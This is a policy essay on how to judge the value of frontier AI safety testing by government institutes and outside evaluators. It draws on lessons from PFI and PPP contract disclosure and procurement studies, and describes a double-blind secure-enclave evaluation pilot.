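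The 86% is therefore the share of significant findings without a documented response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. Evaluators often report to the developer before they publish, as METR did in its first embedded assessments, so the developer may have fixed a problem before the public heard of it. The developer may also have found the problem itself and seen no reason to credit anyone else. Some security fixes are safer to leave unexplained. If a model was about to be replaced, the developer may have dealt with the problem in the next version.

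The study could also make the record look worse than it is, because it covers only published reports and some of the most useful findings may never be published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an option under which evaluators tell the public that a review took place, which developer was reviewed and when, but publish no findings. If developers respond more readily to evaluators they have invited in, the published reports understate how often testing leads to a fix.

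A documented response doesn't prove that the problem is gone. A new filter may block the evaluator's prompts but let similar ones through. Only a repeat test would show that, and the company might not allow one.

Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently. The value of the testing depends heavily on how often they do. If the 25 documented responses were the only ones, developers would have acted on 14% of the significant findings, and at that rate the test in the example would be worth about 8. If developers had also dealt with all the other findings without publicly documenting it, the test would be worth the full 54.5. These figures are only illustrative, since a real response may reduce a risk without removing it. An auditor with access to the companies' internal records could narrow the range considerably without running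 new tests.

Governments' public record was not much better. The Belfer Center researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes could make companies act more consistently.

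### What the institutes have shown for their budgets

The British and American testing institutes have done plenty of work, but officials have published little about what it achieved for the money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AISI in 2025-26, reported in its annual accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employed over 100 technical staff and secured access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026). The department called the publication of AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* a key achievement of the year.

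DSIT placed this work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". Its only key indicator for that outcome was the share of adults who say they came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks, which was 68% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. That indicator would be a strange way to judge AISI, since a test that stopped a model from helping someone build a chemical weapon would not change it.

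The department's research budget for the four years to 2029-30 includes £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year. Dividing the total by 30 models would not give a meaningful cost per model, because the money is for future years and also pays for research. A break-even calculation is more useful. If a disaster would cost £10 billion, AISI would have to reduce the chance of one by 0.6 percentage points a year to cover its budget. Nobody could observe such a small change directly, so an assessment would have to rely on evidence such as the fixes developers made and what they would have done without AISI's tests.

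Parliament has had little help with such an assessment. In February 2026 an MP asked what the department had concluded about the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied by describing AISI's role and its work with companies and national security experts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A committee also had trouble arranging to question AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that the institute had left a July request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. The committee was studying AI and the workforce, not AISI's value for money, but MPs would struggle to assess the institute without being able to question it.

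The National Audit Office has the power to look into this. The recent items on its *Science and innovation* page include an audit of DSIT's 2025-26 accounts, which is meant to check the figures, not to judge whether each programme was worth its cost. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, so a study of its first years would have to cover two departments.

In the United States, the debate has been mostly about the size of the budget. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish it in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, ten times what it was getting. That may well be right for an agency that tests models from five leading developers, but a staff shortage shows only that the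 centre has more work than it can do. To show what the extra $90 million would buy, officials would need to estimate how many more flaws the centre would catch and how many of its warnings anyone would heed. A Senate bill's provisions on the centre include a progress report, which would be an obvious place for that estimate.

### What carries over from PFI

Some of PFI's problems can't arise in AI evaluation, while others could return in a slightly different form.

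| Feature | PFI contract | AI evaluation | Does the PFI experience apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A building and services for decades | A finding, often out of date within months | No |
| Source of the value | Use of the building | Decisions that the finding changes | No |
| Long-term debt | About 90% of the finance | Normally none | No |
| Whom secrecy protects | Mainly the parties to the contract | Often a developer outside the contract | Only partly |
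| Regular payments | Unitary charge | Retainers, where an agency uses them | Yes |
| Dependence on one supplier | The project company | A developer for access, an evaluator for its secret test | Yes |
| Missing baselines | Few records of conventional projects | Few records of missed flaws | Yes |

A firm with a three-month contract to test a model can't borrow against decades of future payments, as the Norfolk and Norwich hospital's investors did. An agency that stops using the firm doesn't have to repay the firm's lenders or cancel interest rate swaps. The firm may still charge too much, but only until the contract ends.

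Secrecy is harder to deal with than it was in PFI. Suppose AISI hires a firm to test an unreleased model that a developer has supplied under a separate access agreement. AISI and the firm might both be willing to publish the result, but the developer could object even though it never signed their contract. In Edinburgh, by contrast, the company that objected had signed the contract. A law that made AISI publish its supplier contracts would reveal the firm's fee and duties, but the developer might still control whether the result is published through the access agreement.

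Retainers are the closest equivalent to the unitary charge. An agency might pay an evaluator £3 million a year for five years to be available whenever a new model arrives. At a discount rate of 3.5%, those payments are worth about £13.5 million today, and the agency could compare them with the cost of its own team, much as PFI officials compared a private hospital with a public one. This comparison would cover only cost. If the cheaper team caught 70% of flaws and the other caught 80%, each of the cheaper team's tests in the example would be worth 8.5 less, which could easily outweigh the saving. An agency could also end up paying for evaluators with nothing to test, as Liverpool paid for an empty school, although developers currently release models often enough to make that unlikely.

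An agency may also come to depend on one evaluator. If a firm owns a secret test, the agency has to go back to that firm whenever it wants to compare a new model with earlier ones. The firm can raise its price, as PFI companies could when a school wanted a small alteration. The agency could protect itself by owning the questions or keeping the right to pass them to another evaluator. An evaluator's dependence on a developer for access is harder to escape. Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, can't stop the hope of future access from influencing their current findings.

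The most important similarity is that both kinds of contract lack baselines. Departments never recorded overruns on conventionally procured hospitals, for example. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tells them to collect and apply lessons from the AI systems they buy, which suggests that they do not yet do so routinely.

The evaluators already use baselines to interpret a model's score. AISI compares each model with people or with other models, because a score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how well an expert or last year's model would do. To measure the value of the testing itself, someone would also have to record, for each test, what the developer planned before the test, what it did afterwards, and which flaws later came to light in models that had passed. An institute that had found six real flaws and later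 learned of three it had missed would know that it had caught at most two-thirds of them.

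## Whether disclosure helps and what it costs

An institute that kept a record of the flaws it found and missed would still have to decide how much of that record to publish. Several governments have made similar decisions about PPP contracts and chosen openness. In studies of ordinary government purchases, advertising a tender usually attracted more bidders, but the winners sometimes did worse work. There is little evidence on whether publishing signed contracts helps or harms.

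### What open PPP regimes publish

*Disclosure of Project and Contract Information in Public-Private Partnerships* (Shukla and Lopes, 2013), written for the World Bank Institute, reviewed 11 national and state governments. Nine normally put PPP contracts online, and about half of those did so without redactions. Brazil's federal government could do this easily because its contracts are usually the draft from the tender, which is already public, plus a page or two with the winner's price.

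The Australian state of Victoria publishes contracts worth more than A$10 million, with a plain-language summary of each PPP. The summary names the investors and lenders and breaks down the public sector comparator, including the discount rate. But the state blacks out many of the numbers in the contracts. In one road contract, readers could see the method for calculating each quarterly payment but none of the amounts. Victoria also withholds the financial model, and it discloses that it will deduct payments for poor performance but not how much.

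British Columbia publishes redacted contracts, brief summaries and audit reports, but not the operators' performance reports. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee struggled to find out investors' returns under PFI, but under PF2 the Treasury required project companies to supply forecast and actual returns for publication. The government signed only a few PF2 deals, so the rule revealed little about returns across the whole programme.

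The World Bank's *A Framework for Disclosure in Public-Private Partnerships* (2017) recommends publishing investors' forecast returns once the finance is in place, but their actual returns only if the government has invested in the project or supported it substantially. Each contract would have a schedule listing the confidential parts, the reason for each and the date its confidentiality ends, and auditors would see everything. In Nigeria, Adamawa State's *Disclosure Framework for Adawama* (2024) requires officials to publish a summary of any renegotiation within 30 days, and performance figures within a year of a project's opening.

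Performance figures can attract more attention than contracts. In the World Economic Forum's *3 reasons public-private partnerships should be transparent* (2015), the former head of a Brazilian state's PPP unit recalls putting full performance reports for every project online in 2012. The governor called the next morning to ask why newspapers were reporting that one of the state's most successful projects was failing to meet quality standards.

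Some partnerships were not very opaque to begin with. In *Explaining transparency in Public-Private Partnerships*, Reynaers and Grimmelikhuijsen (2015) focused on whether the public client and private partner in four Dutch partnerships could themselves get and interpret the information they needed. They found that transparency was high for inputs but lower for processes and outputs. Outputs were clearest where established standards defined what the partnership should deliver, and less clear where people disputed those standards. Audits of an AI developer's safety culture have the same difficulty, because their standards are also disputed.

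Four partnerships are too few to show what is typical. Shukla and Lopes also acknowledged that there was not yet a body of evidence linking PPP disclosure to better projects. The best studies of disclosure's effects therefore cover ordinary procurement.

### Does publication bring better bids?

The largest of these studies, *Lights on the shadows of public procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020), examined whether transparency reduced corruption risks in more than 3.5 million European government contracts from 2006 to 2015. It measured the risk by single bidding, which occurs when only one firm bids in a market that should be competitive. Single bidding is a warning sign because a corrupt official can write a tender that only a favoured firm can win.

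The Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017) reports that each extra item of useful information a buyer published reduced single bidding by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The researchers counted items published before the award, such as the selection criteria and the length of the contract, separately from those published afterwards, such as the winner's name and the final price. Only the information published before the award had a significant effect.

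Contracts with a single bidder cost 7.1% more on average. If buyers published five more items per contract, single bidding would fall by 2 to 3.5 percentage points, which would reduce average prices by between

0.02 × 7.1% = 0.14% and 0.035 × 7.1% = 0.25%.

Across the EU, that comes to between €3.6 billion and €6.3 billion a year. The calculation assumes that the extra bidders would cause the whole price difference. The difference may be larger in some countries. *Are we paying too much* (Ijas, 2026) found that in Finland, having two or more bidders was associated with 15% lower costs than having one.

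The result for information published after the award is weaker evidence against publishing contracts than it looks. The winner's name and the final price reveal far less than a full contract would, and they are published too late to attract bidders to the same tender. PFI's critics hoped that a hospital trust could read other trusts' contracts and negotiate better terms. If it did so with the same number of bidders, a measure of single bidding would not show the improvement.

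Slovakia is a closer test of publishing whole contracts, because it has required public bodies to put them online since January 2011. Hivos' *Measuring the benefits of open contracting* reports that the share of contracts with a single bidder fell by 19 percentage points after the change, and the average contract attracted two more bids. But interviews confirmed that new staff, other new regulations and changing norms explained at least part of the improvement.

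The same research covered Mexico and Paraguay, which had made procurement data easier to find and use. In Mexico, competition increased in tenders that were already competitive, but the share of single-bidder contracts rose in the very short run. Paraguay's tenders stayed open eight days longer on average but attracted slightly fewer bids. Across the three countries, the researchers found no consistent effect of any size. All three had already published a good deal before the reforms, so publishing more may have had less effect.

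### When more competition means worse work

Easier access to procurement records seems to have had a drawback in Europe. The EU put its past procurement notices into a single public database that was easy to use and download. *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) compared contracts above and below the EU's size thresholds before and after the change. Officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding, apparently because journalists and campaigners were watching more closely and national regulators were learning from the data.

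Those contracts also became more likely to need costly changes later. The researchers argue that this happens because officials often know privately which suppliers are reliable, and open bidding makes it harder to use that knowledge. The 2019 version of the paper, quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*, also reported lower prices. Performance suffered most when the supplier was new, the project was complex or officials had chosen on price alone.

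US agencies must advertise contracts expected to exceed $25,000 on a central website. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2025) compares defence contracts on either side of that threshold and finds a similar trade-off. Advertising increased the number of bids by about 60% and reduced prices by 6%, but it made cost overruns 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely. Performance worsened mainly in services and complex work, and mostly because different firms won the contracts. The same firms did not perform much worse when contracts were advertised.

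Carril and colleagues estimate that the Defense Department could save $104 million a year by advertising nearly all of its simplest purchases and far fewer complex ones. An earlier Italian study of a similar rule found lower prices and no increase in delays. However, the Italian auctions excluded very low bids, which may have kept out some of the firms most likely to overrun.

AI evaluation is a complex service, so this is a reason not to choose evaluators on price. A 6% saving on a £400,000 contract is £24,000, but in the invented example from the previous section, catching 79% of flaws instead of 80% would reduce the value of each test by £850,000.

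But the harm found in both studies came from how officials chose suppliers. An agency could choose an evaluator based on its record, sign the contract and then publish the terms. Neither study gives much reason to think this would make the evaluator's work worse.

Publication might still help firms to collude, because members of a cartel can use published bids to check whether anyone has undercut the agreed price. The University of Bristol's *Transparency in public procurement is necessary, but not for all to see* recommends delaying the release of some information, so that a firm that undercuts the others can profit for longer before they find out. Because there are so few specialist AI evaluators, an agency has reason to delay publishing detailed bids, though it can publish the total price of the winning bid.

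### How the double-blind evaluation worked

Neither the model's weights nor the evaluator's questions can safely be published. One solution is to run the test on a computer that hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Google DeepMind tried this with outside evaluators in a pilot announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

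The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a key. With that key, the chip signs a "hash", or fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If somebody changes the software before it loads, the fingerprint changes too.

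Trask and colleagues describe the procedure for a double-blind test:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them launches the enclave. That party's only special power is to switch it off.
2. Each side gets the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the software it expects.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the questions.
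4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both through encrypted connections. They also upload their code, and can black out the secret parts.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

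The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, tested it with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects like chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

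OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software, had tried a similar method in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes that trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
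|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows from a public biology dataset | Unpublished safety prompts |
| Code that runs the model | Visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |

The 2026 pilot is much better evidence that companies and evaluators will trust the method with real secrets, because both sides had something to lose, whereas a leak in 2024 would have harmed nobody. In early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues found that existing ways of giving outsiders access did particularly little to protect the evaluators' privacy.

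### What the enclave leaves unproved

The signed fingerprint proves only that a genuine chip loaded a particular set of software, so someone still has to inspect the software to check that it is harmless. In the pilot, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys.

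The choice of cloud provider created another weakness. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but an evaluator worried about Google would prefer to use another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did.

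Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilot used a single processor, whereas the biggest models need many working together, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. The computing overhead is less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues consider the legal agreements and code reviews a bigger obstacle. That could be a serious problem for an evaluator that gets less than a week with a model, unless the parties settle the paperwork beforehand.

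An enclave can't show by itself that the tested model is the one the public will use. Beers and Toner (2025) suggest in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that future versions could stop a developer from replacing an audited model with an unaudited one. An enclave also can't improve a weak set of questions or make anyone act on the answers. Trask and colleagues' paper explains how the test worked but doesn't give Gemini's scores.

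### Public design and private questions

An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still tell readers what the test measures. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators hide a benchmark's content, including its questions, answers and scoring rules. Evaluators would still publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

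The owner of the SAT, an American college admissions test, guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. For a chemistry benchmark such as DualChem, the equivalent of those studies would be evidence that models with higher scores give people more help.

The US government also has a precedent in NIST, which has long tested face recognition software on secret images. NIST publishes reports that rank the companies' products and analyse their errors, including differences between demographic groups. A tester can therefore publish a named company's results without revealing the test, though a report on chemical weapons would need more editing before publication.

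Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers, and published only the strongest result. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would still beat the average by about 20 points. Evaluators could deal with this by publishing how many versions the developer submitted.

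Truong and colleagues would also hide the rule that combines the answers into a final score. Economic models partly support this, because a developer that doesn't know how much each part of a test counts has to do well on all of them. But readers then can't tell whether a high score reflects strong safeguards against serious harms or good behavior in trivial cases. Evaluators could publish a separate score for each type of harm and keep the weighting secret until they retire the test.

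### Matching each remedy to what it protects

Different parts of an AI evaluation agreement need different remedies, so the table matches each part with a remedy and with someone who could check it.

| What the parties might hide | Remedy | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Total price, scope, conflicts of interest and publication rights | Publish at signing, or at the model's release if the agreement would reveal an unannounced model | Anyone |
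| Cost breakdowns and margins | Delay until after the next similar tender | The state auditor |
| Dangerous findings | Publish a summary and delay or withhold the details | The state auditor and a legislative committee |
| Test questions | Keep secret until the evaluator retires them | A second evaluator |
| Model weights | Keep secret and use an enclave where possible | The evaluator, within the limits of the enclave |

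The terms in the first row deserve publication because readers need them to judge the evaluator's findings, even though the evidence that publication improves contracts is weak. For everything else, the World Bank's schedule of redactions is a good model because it requires the parties to give a reason for each redaction and say when it ends. Dangerous details need a review date instead of automatic release, since a recipe for a chemical weapon remains dangerous after the developer has replaced the model.

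John Hutton used the auditor's access as a reason to publish nothing more about PFI hospitals. Under an evaluation contract, the auditor would check only what the parties had good reason to withhold, and could report that a redaction was unjustified. A legislative committee would need secure facilities and technical advice, but Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already reads classified papers. Neither an auditor nor a committee would normally have a right to see a private agreement between a developer and an evaluator unless a law gave it one.

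The paperwork for disclosure should be manageable. Shukla and Lopes say that scanning a contract and putting it online costs almost nothing, and that officials should already be compiling most of the information needed for a summary. The World Bank warns of other problems, including lawsuits and delayed tenders, and adds that the public may be unable to understand a complex contract even when it is online. A two-page summary would help most readers more than the full text, but experts need the full text to check the summary.

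Firms could also get around the rules by marking too much as confidential. Victoria's default is to publish everything except trade secrets and genuinely confidential information, yet the published version of its road contract had no payment figures. An auditor with the full text could at least catch the worst cases.

### Would developers refuse to be tested?

The most serious objection to publication rules is that a developer that dislikes them can leave a voluntary testing programme. PPP investors seem to have tolerated a lot of disclosure. Peru, Chile and Brazil publish their contracts in full and have still found investors, although Shukla and Lopes chose their cases partly for having active or well-known programmes. An article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, argues that ending commercial secrecy in PPPs altogether would be well worth any extra cost in the bids.

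A developer's threat to leave is more credible than a PPP investor's. An investor who leaves a PPP gives up decades of payments, while a developer that stops giving testers free access loses no fee, though it may lose useful warnings and some goodwill.

Whether publication is worth that risk depends on how much it changes developers' behaviour. In the invented example, a test is worth twice as much if developers heed all its warnings as it is if they heed half. Suppose publication raises the share they heed from h₀ to h₁ but drives away a share d of the developers. The public gains if

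(1 − d) × h₁ > h₀.

If publication raised the share from 50% to 70%, the public would gain as long as fewer than 29% of developers left. If publication didn't change how developers respond, the public would lose from every departure. The 29% figure assumes that the developers that leave are no more dangerous than those that stay, which is probably too optimistic, because a developer that expects bad findings has the most reason to leave.

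Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop because developers have so far been able to reject any question that outside researchers proposed through OpenMined's system. A legal duty to accept testing, like the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, would make it much harder for developers to threaten to withdraw. Until more governments have such laws, they could start by requiring the evaluators they pay to publish the terms of their government contracts or lose them. At first, governments could ask developers to disclose only who can block publication.
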